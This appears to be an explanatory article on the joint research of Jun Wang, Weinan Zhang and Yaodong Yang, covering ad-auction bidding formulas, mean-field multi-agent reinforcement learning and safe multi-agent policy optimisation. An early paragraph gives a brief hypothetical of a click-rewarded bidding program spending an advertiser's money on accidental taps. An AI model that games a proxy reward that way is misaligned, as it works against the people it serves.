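# Jun Wang's former doctoral students Yaodong Yang and Weinan Zhang, and the research they share

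## Jun Wang's group at UCL and its work on advertising auctions, to 2016

Jun Wang is a professor of computer science at University College London (UCL). Weinan Zhang and Yaodong Yang both took doctorates there, published with him, and now run research groups in China. Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University works on reinforcement learning and agents, and Yang's group at Peking University works on AI alignment and safe reinforcement learning. In the earliest of the shared work, between 2013 and 2016, Wang, Zhang and another UCL doctoral student, Shuai Yuan, worked out how a computer program should bid for advertising space on web pages.

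Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error to choose actions that earn the most reward over time. The reward is a number that the designer defines, such as points in a game or clicks on an advertisement. An agent may benefit from giving up some reward now to earn more later. It observes its situation and chooses an action using a rule called a policy, which is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy in response to the rewards received, so that the total increases.

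Alignment means making an AI system act according to human intentions and values. This is difficult partly because a reward is only a proxy for what people want. For example, people often tap advertisements on their phones by accident. A bidding program rewarded for clicks would spend the advertiser's money on these taps, even though the advertiser wants customers and the taps bring none.

### Three careers

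Wang received his doctorate from Delft University of Technology in 2008. *Jun Wang*, a profile on the website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's John Hopcroft Center for Computer Science, lists his interests as information retrieval (the science behind search engines), recommender systems, computational advertising and multi-agent reinforcement learning. He co-founded the UCL start-up MediaGamma and served as its chief scientist. Besides his chair in London, he has held a post at ShanghaiTech University, whose *Distinguished Adjunct Professors* (2024) includes him.

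Zhang earned his first degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2011 and his doctorate at UCL in 2016, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *张伟楠*, and returned to Shanghai that year as an assistant professor. He and Wang continued to publish together after the move. Wang co-authored six of the ten selected papers from 2016 and 2017 in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Weinan Zhang*, and *Jun Wang 0012*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists joint papers as late as 2025.

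Yang came later, after studying at the University of Science and Technology of China and at Imperial College London. His UCL doctoral thesis was on multi-agent learning. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, he also worked at the insurer American International Group, at Huawei's British research arm and at King's College London. He then moved to Peking University, where by December 2023 he was leading the PKU Alignment and Interaction Lab, according to SCAI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023). *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020), a survey of their field, lists UCL and Huawei as addresses for both, so they shared an employer as well as a university.

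Neither Shanghai Jiao Tong University nor Peking University's page *Yaodong Yang* names a doctoral supervisor. The connection to Wang is therefore inferred from the UCL degrees and the joint papers.

All three names are common enough to cause mistakes. The dblp bibliography has separate entries for well over a hundred Jun Wangs, and another Weinan Zhang works at Harbin Institute of Technology. Another Yaodong Yang is the easiest to mistake for his namesake, because he also publishes on multi-agent reinforcement learning and also worked for Huawei, though in Hong Kong. His website, *dong's personal blog*, lists a master's degree from Tianjin University and doctoral study at the Chinese University of Hong Kong from 2022.

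### How software buys an advertisement

Zhang's thesis, *Optimal real-time bidding for display advertising* (2016), concerns a market that emerged in the second half of the 2000s. When someone opens a web page with space for an advertisement, the publisher offers that single showing, called an impression, for sale. An ad exchange sends a description of the slot and the visitor to firms that buy on behalf of advertisers. Each firm's software estimates how likely the visitor is to click and returns a bid, often with a limit of about a tenth of a second (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, *Real-Time Bidding Benchmarking with iPinYou Dataset*, 2014). The highest bidder's advertisement appears as the page finishes loading. One buying firm handled 2.5 million requests a second at its peak, according to Wang, Zhang and Yuan's monograph *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting*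 (2016; published edition 2017).

At the time, most of these were second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the highest losing bid. A bidder with unlimited money does best by bidding exactly what the impression is worth, which is vθ if a click is worth v and has probability θ. Rivals' bids set the price, so bidding more adds only wins that cost more than they are worth, and bidding less gives up wins that would have made a profit.

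Real campaigns have a fixed budget and run for a limited time. A bid that makes sense for one slot may use up money that would have bought more clicks on later slots, which the program has not yet seen when it bids.

### The optimal bid under a budget

Zhang, Yuan and Wang published a solution in 2014. Zhang, Ren and Wang (2016), in *Optimal Real-Time Bidding Frameworks Discussion*, set out the derivation in a more general form. Suppose the campaign wants clicks, will face T auctions and has a budget B. Write w(b) for the probability that a bid b wins, and p(θ) for how common each click probability is among the slots on offer. The task is to find a bidding function b(θ), a rule that turns any click probability into a bid, so as to

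maximise T ∫ θ · w(b(θ)) · p(θ) dθ

subject to T ∫ b(θ) · w(b(θ)) · p(θ) dθ = B.

The first line is the expected number of clicks. The second is the expected spending, simplified by counting every win against the budget at the bid price, although the winner of a second-price auction usually pays less.

What makes the problem awkward is the shared budget, which ties the bid for each slot to the bids for all the others. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, unties them. It is a number that puts a price on breaking a limit, so that one can solve a problem with a limit as if it had none. Here λ converts money into clicks: at the best solution, one more unit of budget buys λ more clicks. Instead of forbidding overspending, the bidder subtracts λ clicks for every unit spent, and can then choose the bid for each slot separately, by making

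θ · w(b) − λ · b · w(b) = (θ − λb) · w(b)

as large as possible.

The answer depends on how the chance of winning grows with the bid. The 2014 paper tried w(b) = b/(c + b), a curve that climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The constant c describes the market, since a bid equal to c wins half the time. The slope of this curve is c/(c + b)². Setting the derivative of the expression above to zero gives

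(θ − λb) · c/(c + b)² = λ · b/(c + b).

Multiply both sides by (c + b)² and collect terms, and this becomes b² + 2cb = cθ/λ. Adding c² to both sides turns the left side into (b + c)², so

b = √(c² + cθ/λ) − c.

The only remaining unknown is λ. A larger λ lowers every bid and therefore total spending, so a computer can search for the λ at which expected spending equals the budget.

With c = 50 and λ = 0.00001, a click probability of 0.001, roughly the average for desktop display advertising, gives a bid of √(2,500 + 5,000) − 50, or about 36.6. A probability of 0.002 gives √(2,500 + 10,000) − 50, or about 61.8. The second slot is worth twice as much, but the bid is only 69 per cent higher. The table extends the example, and its last column shows the average price a winner would pay in a second-price auction with this winning curve.

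| Click probability θ | Bid | Chance of winning | Average price if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 20.7 | 29% | 9.2 |
| 0.001 | 36.6 | 42% | 15.0 |
| 0.002 | 61.8 | 55% | 22.8 |
| 0.004 | 100.0 | 67% | 32.4 |

The bids level off because each increase in the bid adds less to the chance of winning. Going from 61.8 to 100 raises that chance by only 11 or 12 percentage points, and under this accounting the bidder also pays the higher price in all the auctions that 61.8 would have won. The money is therefore better spread over cheaper slots. In their talk *Optimal Real-Time Bidding for Display Advertising*, Yuan and Zhang drew the same lesson, that advertisers should bid on more impressions instead of concentrating on a few valuable ones. They contrasted this approach with earlier research, which had mostly used linear bids, proportional to the estimated value, and reported that tests on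 recorded data and on a working bidding system supported their result.

### How much depends on the simplification

Zhang and colleagues redid the calculation in 2016 using the price that the winner of a second-price auction expects to pay. The winning curve then drops out of the formula and the optimal bid is b = θ/λ, so the bid doubles when the click probability doubles. This is the unlimited-money strategy with 1/λ in place of the value of a click. *Bidding Machine* (2018), a later paper on the same problem, also treats the earlier formula as suited to first-price auctions, where the winner pays the amount bid, and uses a linear rule for second-price auctions.

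First-price accounting alone does not produce the curved rule either. Wang and colleagues show that if market prices are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the optimal bid is linear even when the full bid is deducted from the budget. The curve requires both first-price accounting and a chance of winning that rises more slowly as bids increase. The claim that the optimal bid is non-linear therefore applies to one model of the market, which the usual second-price auction did not quite match.

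There were two reasons for the simplification of treating the full bid as the cost. First, some exchanges set "soft floor" prices, below which a winner could end up paying its own bid, so the bid was a safe upper bound on the cost. Second, Zhang and colleagues point out that a plan that matches expected spending to the budget will overshoot about half the time, and the campaign then ends early. Budgeting for the full bid leaves a margin. In the example above, the real price is less than half the bid in every row, so a campaign that kept to that λ would finish with most of its money unspent.

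### The iPinYou contest and its data

Academic researchers had almost no way to test such formulas, because advertising firms kept their records private. iPinYou, a Beijing company that bought advertising for its clients, gave them one in 2013 by running an international contest in three seasons. Entrants wrote bidding strategies to get the best result, such as the most clicks, from a fixed budget. Yuan and Zhang won first prize in the third season. Wang's profile at Shanghai Jiao Tong University states more broadly that his team won the first global contest of this kind, with more than 80 participants. The prize is good evidence that the group could build a working bidder, but weaker evidence for the formula, because the entry combined offline algorithms with adjustments made during the contest.

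The contest data may have mattered more than the prize. In March 2014 iPinYou released about 35 gigabytes of logs, which the UCL group hosted and documented. The nine campaigns with full records contain 19.5 million impressions and 14,790 clicks, at a total cost of 16,000 yuan. On average, there was one click for about every 1,300 impressions, and each click cost a little over one yuan. Results varied enough between advertisers and users to make it worth pricing each impression separately. The nine advertisers paid similar prices per impression, but a click cost the telecom company about twenty times as much as it cost a firm promoting a shopping app on phones, where Zhang and colleagues suspected that some clicks were accidental taps. For one online retailer, the click rate reached 30 per cent among users tagged as shopping for clothes, shoes or bags and stayed near 0.1 per cent among everyone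 else.

Researchers replay the logs to test new bidding strategies. The strategy bids on each recorded impression, and if its bid beats the recorded market price, it wins the slot, pays that price and gets the click if there was one. This method takes few resources and is repeatable, which made the data a standard test. *RTBAgent* (2025), which describes a bidding agent based on a language model, still relies on these ten days of 2013. But the logs include the price and any click only for auctions that iPinYou won, about 24 per cent of those it entered in the training data. Replays also don't capture how rivals would react to the new strategy's bids, however aggressive.

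### One bidder and a budget

The theory also assumed that rivals do not respond to the bidder. A real auction of this kind has thousands of participants, and Zhang and colleagues thought it almost impossible to analyse each one's strategy, so they treated the market price as a random number. The formula represents all the competition through w(b). This was not multi-agent learning, in which several agents learn at once and change each other's results.

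This work was not safety research either. The budget constraint, with its multiplier λ, limits an advertiser's spending. The monograph has a chapter on fraud and a section on controlling risk, but that risk is also financial. A trading firm may promise advertisers clicks at a fixed price and then buy the impressions at auction, hoping to get each click for less. Zhang and Wang had studied in 2015 how such a firm could divide its bids among several campaigns to maximise expected profit while holding the variance of that profit at a set level.

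The bidding work led to reinforcement learning. The formula sets one bidding curve for an entire campaign, so if clicks or prices differ from the forecast, the budget runs out early or is left over. Wang and colleagues describe one remedy, a feedback controller that compares results with the target during the campaign and scales the bids up or down. In *Real-Time Bidding by Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, Cai, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2017), with Wang among the co-authors, treated the campaign as a sequence of decisions, in which each bid affects the money left for later auctions and the clicks are the reward. They tested this method on the iPinYou logs and on a much larger dataset from another Chinese firm, YOYI, with 441.7 million impressions from eight days in January 2016. The method still had only one learning agent, although the monograph had already mentioned the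 study of many bidding agents, each learning and with its own incentives, as a question of great interest.

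## Learning with many agents, 2017 to 2021

The bidding formula treated all of an advertiser's rivals as one random price. From 2017 Wang's group worked on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn while interacting with each other, a case the formula left out. The first experiments used small teams of units in a video game. Within about a year the group was simulating up to a million agents and using an approximation from physics to make learning in large populations manageable.

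### From text generation to simulated armies

The group had already used reinforcement learning outside advertising. In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to write poems, speeches and music one symbol at a time. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell these sequences from real ones, and its estimate of the probability that a sequence was real became the first network's reward. Such pairs of networks usually learn through slight changes to the output, but when the output is a word, there may be no other word slightly different from it. Yu and colleagues therefore used a policy gradient, a method that makes choices that lead to a high reward more likely. Zhang and Wang wrote the paper with two researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, but Yang was not an author.

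Yang and Wang, without Zhang, then worked on the game StarCraft with others at UCL and the Chinese company Alibaba. *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* (Peng, Wen and colleagues, 2017) presented BiCNet, a network that controls a team of soldiers and passes information along the team in both directions before each soldier acts. It learned tactics that experienced players use, such as concentrating fire on one enemy without wasting shots. Peng and colleagues report that BiCNet outperformed the other methods in four of five battles against the game's built-in program. However, one of the four was a tie, and the leads in the other three were only three to seven percentage points over 100 test games, which chance could explain. The built-in program also followed a fixed policy, so only BiCNet's side was learning.

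*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017), a platform for much larger groups, came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and UCL, with Zhang and Wang as corresponding authors. The Yang cited here is Jiacheng Yang, not Yaodong. The platform ran up to a million agents on one server by letting them share a network, with a code to identify each agent. In one game, agents could eat food or kill each other to monopolise it. They learned to rush for the food first and to attack when two of them came close.

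In a related project, all three men and their colleagues put learning agents into a simulated natural setting to see whether principles from the real world also describe an artificial population (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2018, *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*).

### Why large groups are hard

Yang, Zhang and Wang also developed the best-developed method of this period together, with Rui Luo, Minne Li and Ming Zhou. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo et al., 2018) starts from the action value, Q(s, a), which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. An agent that knows these values can choose the action with the highest one.

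When several agents act at once, the reward depends on the joint action, which is the combination of all their actions. If each agent has five possible actions, every added agent multiplies the number of joint actions by five, so ten agents have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. An agent would need a value for each of these joint actions in every situation.

The simplest approach is independent Q-learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. But this environment changes whenever another agent learns, so an action that used to work may fail, and the usual guarantee that Q-learning will converge no longer holds.

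### Replacing the neighbours by their average

Yang and colleagues used a mean-field approximation, which replaces an agent's many separate interactions by one interaction with the average of its neighbours:

Q(s, a¹, …, aᴺ) ≈ Q(s, aʲ, āʲ).

Here aʲ is agent j's own action and āʲ is its neighbours' average action. Actions such as "attack" have no numerical average, so each action is represented as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the choice. Averaging these rows gives the share of neighbours that chose each action. In the ten-agent example, nine neighbours can be divided among five actions in 715 ways. With the agent's own five actions, that makes 3,575 cases instead of nearly ten million. The input to a neural network also stays the same length however many neighbours there are.

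The derivation first assumes that the joint value is an average over pairs, each made up of agent j and one of its Nʲ neighbours:

Q(s, a¹, …, aᴺ) = (1/Nʲ) Σₖ Q(s, aʲ, aᵏ).

Yang and colleagues then write each neighbour's action as the average plus a deviation and expand Q around the average. The deviations sum to zero, so the first-order terms vanish. A second-order error remains, which they drop because the errors from similar neighbours should tend to cancel. They also bound the error for each neighbour, but this bound depends on how sharply Q curves and does not shrink as the number of neighbours grows.

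In their toy example, averaging loses nothing. Nine agents on a 3 × 3 grid each choose up or down, and the edges wrap round so that each agent has four neighbours. An agent earns −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 when zero, one, two, three or four neighbours match its choice, which is the average over its neighbours if each match counts as 2 and each mismatch as −2. The method would work less well if it mattered which neighbour matched, for instance because one was much stronger than the rest.

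### How the agents learn

After each step, agent j corrects its estimate of the action value:

Qₜ₊₁(s, aʲ, āʲ) = (1 − α) Qₜ(s, aʲ, āʲ) + α [rʲ + γ vₜʲ(s′)].

The reward just received is rʲ, and vₜʲ(s′) is the value the agent expects from the next situation, s′, if everyone follows the current policies. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The toy example has no next situation, so vₜʲ(s′) is zero. Suppose an agent and its four neighbours all choose down, and the agent's estimate for this case is 0.82. The agent earns 2, so with α = 0.1 the new estimate is 0.82 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.82) = 0.938. Repeating the update brings the estimate close to 2.

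There is a circularity here, because each agent's best action depends on its neighbours' average, while the neighbours are choosing in the same way. The algorithm deals with this by alternating. Each agent draws an action from its policy using the previous average. The program computes the new averages from these actions, and each agent then updates its policy to

π(aʲ | s, āʲ) = exp(β Q(s, aʲ, āʲ)) / Σₐ exp(β Q(s, a, āʲ)),

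where the sum runs over all the actions open to it. The number β controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. If two actions are worth 2 and −2, the agent picks the better one about 60 per cent of the time with β = 0.1 and 98 per cent of the time with β = 1. (The paper has a minus sign before β, but that would favour the worst action.)

This version is called MF-Q. A second version, MF-AC, is an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) learns the policy directly and another (the critic) learns the action values used to improve it.

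### Squeezes, magnets and battles

In the Gaussian squeeze, N agents each pick a whole number from 0 to 9, and the group's score depends only on the total x:

G(x) = x · exp(−(x − 400)² / 200²).

The task is like that of traffic controllers who each send some cars onto a main road and want it full but not jammed. Yang and colleagues compared their two methods, MF-Q and MF-AC, with four others: independent Q-learning, two variants of it that favour actions that have often brought high rewards, and a multi-agent actor-critic whose critic takes the other agents' actions as input. Every method did well with 100 agents, but with 500 and 1,000, MF-Q and MF-AC learned the best allocation while the other four failed to learn.

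The larger tests are much better evidence for the method than the 100-agent result, which means little because the task is nearly solved before learning starts. The best total is about 445, and 100 agents choosing at random already reach about 450. A thousand random agents reach about 4,500, where the score is practically zero, so they must learn to lower their total with almost no reward to guide them.

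The Ising model is a standard model of magnetism. Each of 400 agents on a 20 × 20 grid points up or down and gets a higher reward when it matches its neighbours, while a temperature sets the amount of randomness. At low temperatures most agents line up, and above a critical temperature the order breaks down. MF-Q almost exactly matched a conventional physics simulation, with the change occurring at a temperature of about 1.2, without being given the formula for the system's energy. Yang and colleagues present this as the first solution of the Ising model by reinforcement learning of this kind. The result is a good check that the algorithm works, but an easy test of the approximation, because the reward depends on the neighbours only through their average.

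The battle game, which runs on MAgent, gave more mixed results. Two armies of 64 agents fight on a grid, and an agent earns 5 for a kill and 0.2 for hitting an enemy, with small penalties for moving, hitting empty ground and being hit. The team trained MF-Q, MF-AC, independent Q-learning and an ordinary actor-critic for 2,000 rounds each against copies of themselves, then matched them against one another for another 2,000. MF-Q clearly beat independent Q-learning, but independent Q-learning, which ignores the other agents' actions, did far better than MF-AC. The ranking was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents. The choice of basic learning algorithm therefore mattered at least as much as the averaging.

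### What the convergence proof assumes

Yang and colleagues also prove that MF-Q's values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Two of their assumptions, both common in this field, are that agents try every action in every situation infinitely often, with bounded rewards, and that their policies gradually become greedy, so that in the end agents always take the action with the highest value.

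The third assumption is much stronger. It requires that, at every moment of training, the game defined by the agents' current values have one of two kinds of equilibrium. Either the equilibrium gives every agent its best possible result, or it is a saddle point, where no agent gains by changing its own policy and none loses if the others change theirs. Many ordinary games have neither. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, and each would prefer to go first, but a crash is worst for both. If one goes and the other waits, neither gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But the driver who waits does not get the best possible result, and the driver who goes would crash if the other went too. Yang and colleagues call the assumption "a strong constraint" and report that in practice the algorithm converged without it.

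Two of the proof's requirements are also in tension. The step showing that the alternation between policies and averages settles at a single point requires policies to stay sufficiently random, but the assumption of greedy policies requires that randomness to disappear. In the toy grid, once the agents are nearly greedy, everyone pointing up and everyone pointing down are both stable, so there is no single point to reach. The experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

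### How the approximation has held up

The 2018 formula is still in use, and *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) starts from it. Much of the later research addresses what the average leaves out.

Ganapathi Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues (2020), in *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a single average is valid only if the agents have similar aims and abilities. If archers shoot and medics heal, the overall average describes a soldier who does some of each, which matches none of the agents. They instead keep a separate average for each type of agent. They show that this tightens the bound on the error, because the bound no longer includes the distance between each type's average and the overall one. In three MAgent games, their algorithms did better than those with a single average.

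Ma, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that MF-Q can also handle many agents during training but fails rapidly if more are added afterwards. They attribute this to the plain average, which gives a harmless neighbour as much weight as a dangerous one. Their method estimates how much an agent's policy would change if the average were replaced by one neighbour's action, and gives more weight to neighbours that would change it more. They trained with 64 agents on each side of the battle game, tested with up to 400, and report that their method scaled significantly better than MF-Q, independent Q-learning and a version that weights neighbours by attention scores.

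Mathematical theory has also clarified what such methods are meant to find. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) distinguishes mean-field control from mean-field games. In mean-field control, a central planner chooses one policy for the whole population, taking into account how that policy changes the population's behaviour. In a mean-field game, each agent takes the population's behaviour as given and does the best it can for itself. The solution is an equilibrium in which the agents' choices together produce the behaviour they all expected. The two solutions can differ, as when drivers who each pick the fastest route all arrive later than if a planner had assigned the routes.

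By this distinction, the 2018 method falls under games, because each agent maximises its own reward and the goal is a Nash equilibrium. The Gaussian squeeze is closer to a control problem, because all the agents share one objective. An equilibrium there is guaranteed to give the best total only under the special assumption in the proof.

The monograph's theory also applies to a narrower class of systems, those with many interchangeable agents that each have little influence on the others, but it gives firmer guarantees. These guarantees do not extend to an agent with four neighbours on a grid. In one setting with finitely many states and actions, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so a hundred times as many agents cut it to a tenth.

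### Yang's thesis

Yang's doctoral thesis combined the mean-field method with work on comparing strategies and keeping them diverse. In it, he describes the mean-field method as the first provably convergent way to handle the rapid growth in the number of joint actions, but that claim holds only under the assumptions above.

Comparing strategies is difficult when they beat each other in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do. *α-Rank* (2019), a method from other researchers, uses a model of evolution. Each player in the game is represented by a population whose members all use the same strategy. Occasionally one member tries another strategy, which then either dies out or takes over. If the new strategy earns Δ more than the old one, its chance of taking over is

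(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

where m is the size of the population and α (here unrelated to the learning rate) sets how strongly selection favours higher payoffs. With m = 50 and αΔ = 1, the chance is 63 per cent. It is 2 per cent for a strategy that is exactly as good as the old one, and practically zero for one that is worse by the same margin. Takeovers move the game from one combination of strategies to another, and the score of a combination is the share of time that the process spends there in the long run. Rock, paper and scissors each score one third.

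The number of strategy combinations grows exponentially with the number of players, just as the number of joint actions does. Ten players with five strategies each again give 9,765,625 combinations, and the standard calculation needs a table of the possible moves between them. In *α^α-Rank*, Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019) replaced this calculation with one that uses random samples, never stores the full table and adds strategies only as needed. They handled about 33 million combinations, though they concede that in the worst case their method needs about as much computation as the original. Yang wrote the paper with colleagues at Huawei's British research arm, and neither Wang nor Zhang was an author.

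The work on diversity concerns programs that improve by training new strategies against their old ones. If all of a program's strategies are slight variations on one idea, a new kind of opponent can beat them all. Yang measured diversity with determinantal point processes, a tool from probability theory that gives higher probability to sets whose members differ. It computes the determinant of a table of similarities between strategies. For two strategies with similarity c, where 1 means identical, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0 for identical strategies, 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9, and 1 for unrelated ones. Yang reports that algorithms rewarding diversity produced strategies much harder to exploit than those from the best existing methods.

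### SMARTS and MALib

The thesis also applied multi-agent learning to self-driving cars, which must deal with other road users who react to them. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab built a simulator for this problem, SMARTS (2020), with researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and UCL. It lets learning agents practise in traffic, such as at junctions and lane merges. The platform stores driving policies from earlier training and can use them to control the other vehicles, so the traffic can become more varied and realistic as the collection grows.

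MALib (2021), built mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and UCL, is a general framework for training populations of strategies. This kind of training is a repeated cycle of collecting experience from games, training new policies on it and testing them against the existing ones. MALib runs these steps in parallel across many processors. Yang, Zhang and Wang all co-authored it.

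## Reinforcement learning with safety limits, 2021 to 2023

Except for the bidding programs, which had budgets, the agents described so far learned from reward alone. A designer who wanted fewer collisions had to guess how many points to subtract for each one. Safe reinforcement learning measures such harm separately, as a cost, and trains agents to seek reward while keeping the cost below a limit. In 2021 Yang and Wang, with colleagues in Britain, Germany and China, extended this approach to several agents learning together. Two years later Yang's group at Peking University applied a similar limit to language models.

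### The constrained problem

The task is to find a policy π that

maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

R(π) is the policy's expected total reward, C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every second it spends too close to a wall. With d = 25, it may spend up to 25 seconds per run there on average.

As in the bidding work, a Lagrange multiplier λ puts a price on breaking the limit, and the policy then maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − d). The bidder could search for the right λ using forecasts of prices and clicks. Here nobody knows what a policy will cost until it has run, so training adjusts λ along with the policy. After each batch of runs,

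λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the robot's average cost is 40, the limit is 25 and η = 0.01, then λ rises by 0.01 × 15 = 0.15, say from 0.50 to 0.65. Each unit of cost now cancels 0.65 units of reward. If the cost then falls to 20, λ drops by 0.05. The maximum stops λ from going below zero, where it would reward the robot for approaching walls.

This rule has two weaknesses. λ changes only in response to costs that have already occurred, so the policy can exceed the limit during training. The limit also applies to the average cost, so a robot that incurs a cost of 0 in half its runs and 50 in the other half meets a limit of 25.

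### Updates that undo each other

Training several agents at once poses a problem even without safety limits. An agent estimates how to improve from data that its old policy produced, and these estimates become unreliable as the policy changes. Many methods therefore use a trust region, a bound on how far a policy may change in one training step. For a single agent, a small enough step guarantees that the expected reward does not fall. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this guarantee fails when several agents each take such a step at once.

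In their example, two agents each choose a number at random around a mean that they can adjust, and both receive the product of the two numbers. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. The trust region lets each mean move by up to 1. The first agent raises its mean to 0.75 because its partner's number is usually positive. The second lowers its mean to −0.75 because its partner's number is usually negative. Either change alone would have raised the expected reward to 0.1875, but together they make it nine times worse than at the start.

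| Update | First mean | Second mean | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.0625 |
| Both at once | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.5625 |
| One after the other | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.9375 |

Kuba and colleagues' method, Heterogeneous-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation (HATRPO), updates the agents in sequence, and each update takes account of the changes already made. In the example, the second agent's update now uses its partner's mean of 0.75, so the second agent raises its own mean.

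The method rests on an identity about advantages. An action's advantage is the amount by which it beats the policy's average result in that situation. For n agents that share a reward,

A(s, a¹, …, aⁿ) = A¹(s, a¹) + A²(s, a¹, a²) + … + Aⁿ(s, a¹, …, aⁿ),

where each term on the right is the gain from one more agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it. In the example, the first agent's update adds 0.25 and the second's adds 0.75, which together lift the expected reward from −0.0625 to 0.9375. An agent that can find no improvement keeps its old policy and contributes zero, so the total cannot fall. The order of the agents is random in each round.

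An older solution was to give all the agents one shared network, but this rules out some good team strategies. Suppose ten agents earn a reward of 1 only if the first five choose one action and the last five choose the other. Agents with separate policies can do this every time. If they share one policy and nothing tells them apart, they can do no better than each choosing either action with equal probability, which succeeds on average once in 512 attempts.

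Kuba and colleagues tested HATRPO and a simpler version, HAPPO, which caps the change in each action's probability instead of enforcing a trust region exactly. On three StarCraft II maps, every method reached a 100 per cent win rate. In the other tests, where different agents controlled different joints of a simulated robot, both methods beat their rivals, and the lead grew with the number of agents. But each agent corrects for earlier updates by multiplying together the changes in all its predecessors' action probabilities. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) notes that this product quickly becomes noisy for agents late in the order. For instance, ten increases of 20 per cent multiply to a factor of 6.2, and ten decreases of 20 per cent to a factor of 0.11.

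### MACPO

Kuba and colleagues named safety constraints as their next step, and several of them added such constraints the same year. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent its own costs and limits, while all the agents share one reward. An agent's immediate cost depends on its own action, but the other agents can raise its later costs by changing the situation. For example, a car that runs a red light may hit nobody but still make traffic dangerous for other cars soon afterwards.

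Their method, MACPO, uses an upper bound on each agent's cost after an update:

new cost ≤ old cost + predicted effect of the agent's own change + ν × (sum of all agents' policy changes).

The policy changes are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, taken in the situation where each is largest. The factor ν is 4γM/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later costs and M is the largest effect that one action can have on the agent's expected cost. Each round then goes as follows:

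1. Estimate the reward and cost advantages under the current policies, and put the agents in a random order.
2. For the first agent, find how much room the other agents' limits leave. Each agent's remaining margin, divided by its ν, gives a maximum change, and the smallest of these applies.
3. Among the policies within that maximum, keep those for which the agent's own cost, according to the bound, stays under its own limit.
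4. From these, choose the policy with the largest predicted gain in shared reward, after a penalty for the size of the change. Then repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next agent, counting the changes already made.

Gu and colleagues prove that if the first set of policies meets every limit, every later set does too, and the expected reward never falls. Each agent always has a safe option because it can keep its old policy.

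The guarantee requires very small steps. Gu and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their experiments. With that value, if no action changes the expected cost by more than 1, ν is 39,600. An agent with a cost of 22 and a limit of 25 has a margin of 3, which allows a total policy change of about 0.00008. The program they ran on simulated walking robots allowed each agent an average change of 0.0065, more than 80 times as much.

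That program replaces the exact problem with an approximation. For each agent it solves

maximise g·Δθ subject to c + b·Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ.

Δθ is the change in the network's parameters, g and b are the directions in which reward and cost rise fastest, and c is the current cost minus the limit. The matrix H describes how much the policy changes with each change in the parameters, and δ is the size of the trust region. The program checks the step against the data it has collected and shortens it until the estimated reward improves and the estimated cost meets the limit. If the approximation permits no step, the agent takes one that only lowers its cost.

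### MAPPO-Lagrangian

The matrix H grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes MACPO computationally demanding for large networks. Its companion, MAPPO-Lagrangian, avoids H by combining the two advantages into one score, the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. Each agent in turn takes five training steps on this score and adjusts λ after each step. A change in an action's probability counts only up to 20 per cent. In the published procedure, λ returns to zero at the start of every agent's turn, whereas the simple rule above carries it over from one round to the next.

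### Tests on simulated robots

Gu and colleagues built two sets of tests in which several agents each control part of a robot. A four-legged "ant" walks along a corridor and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it falls over or comes within 1.8 metres of a wall. A two-legged "cheetah" shares its corridor with moving bombs and incurs the same cost when it comes within 9 metres of one. In another task, two robot arms must fit a peg into a hole without touching marked areas.

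The experiments compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with HAPPO, MAPPO and IPPO, which all ignore costs. Across five random seeds, both new methods brought costs to zero or nearly zero, even from unsafe starting policies, while the other three largely exceeded the limits. MACPO's costs fell more steadily. MAPPO-Lagrangian was less stable early on, because five steps can be too few to solve the constrained problem, but it generally earned more reward than MACPO. On the ant tasks it also earned more than MAPPO. Neither new method earned more than HAPPO on any task, so enforcing the limits did reduce reward.

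These results show that the limits work. They are weaker evidence for the multi-agent theory, because no other safe method took part.

### What the guarantee covers

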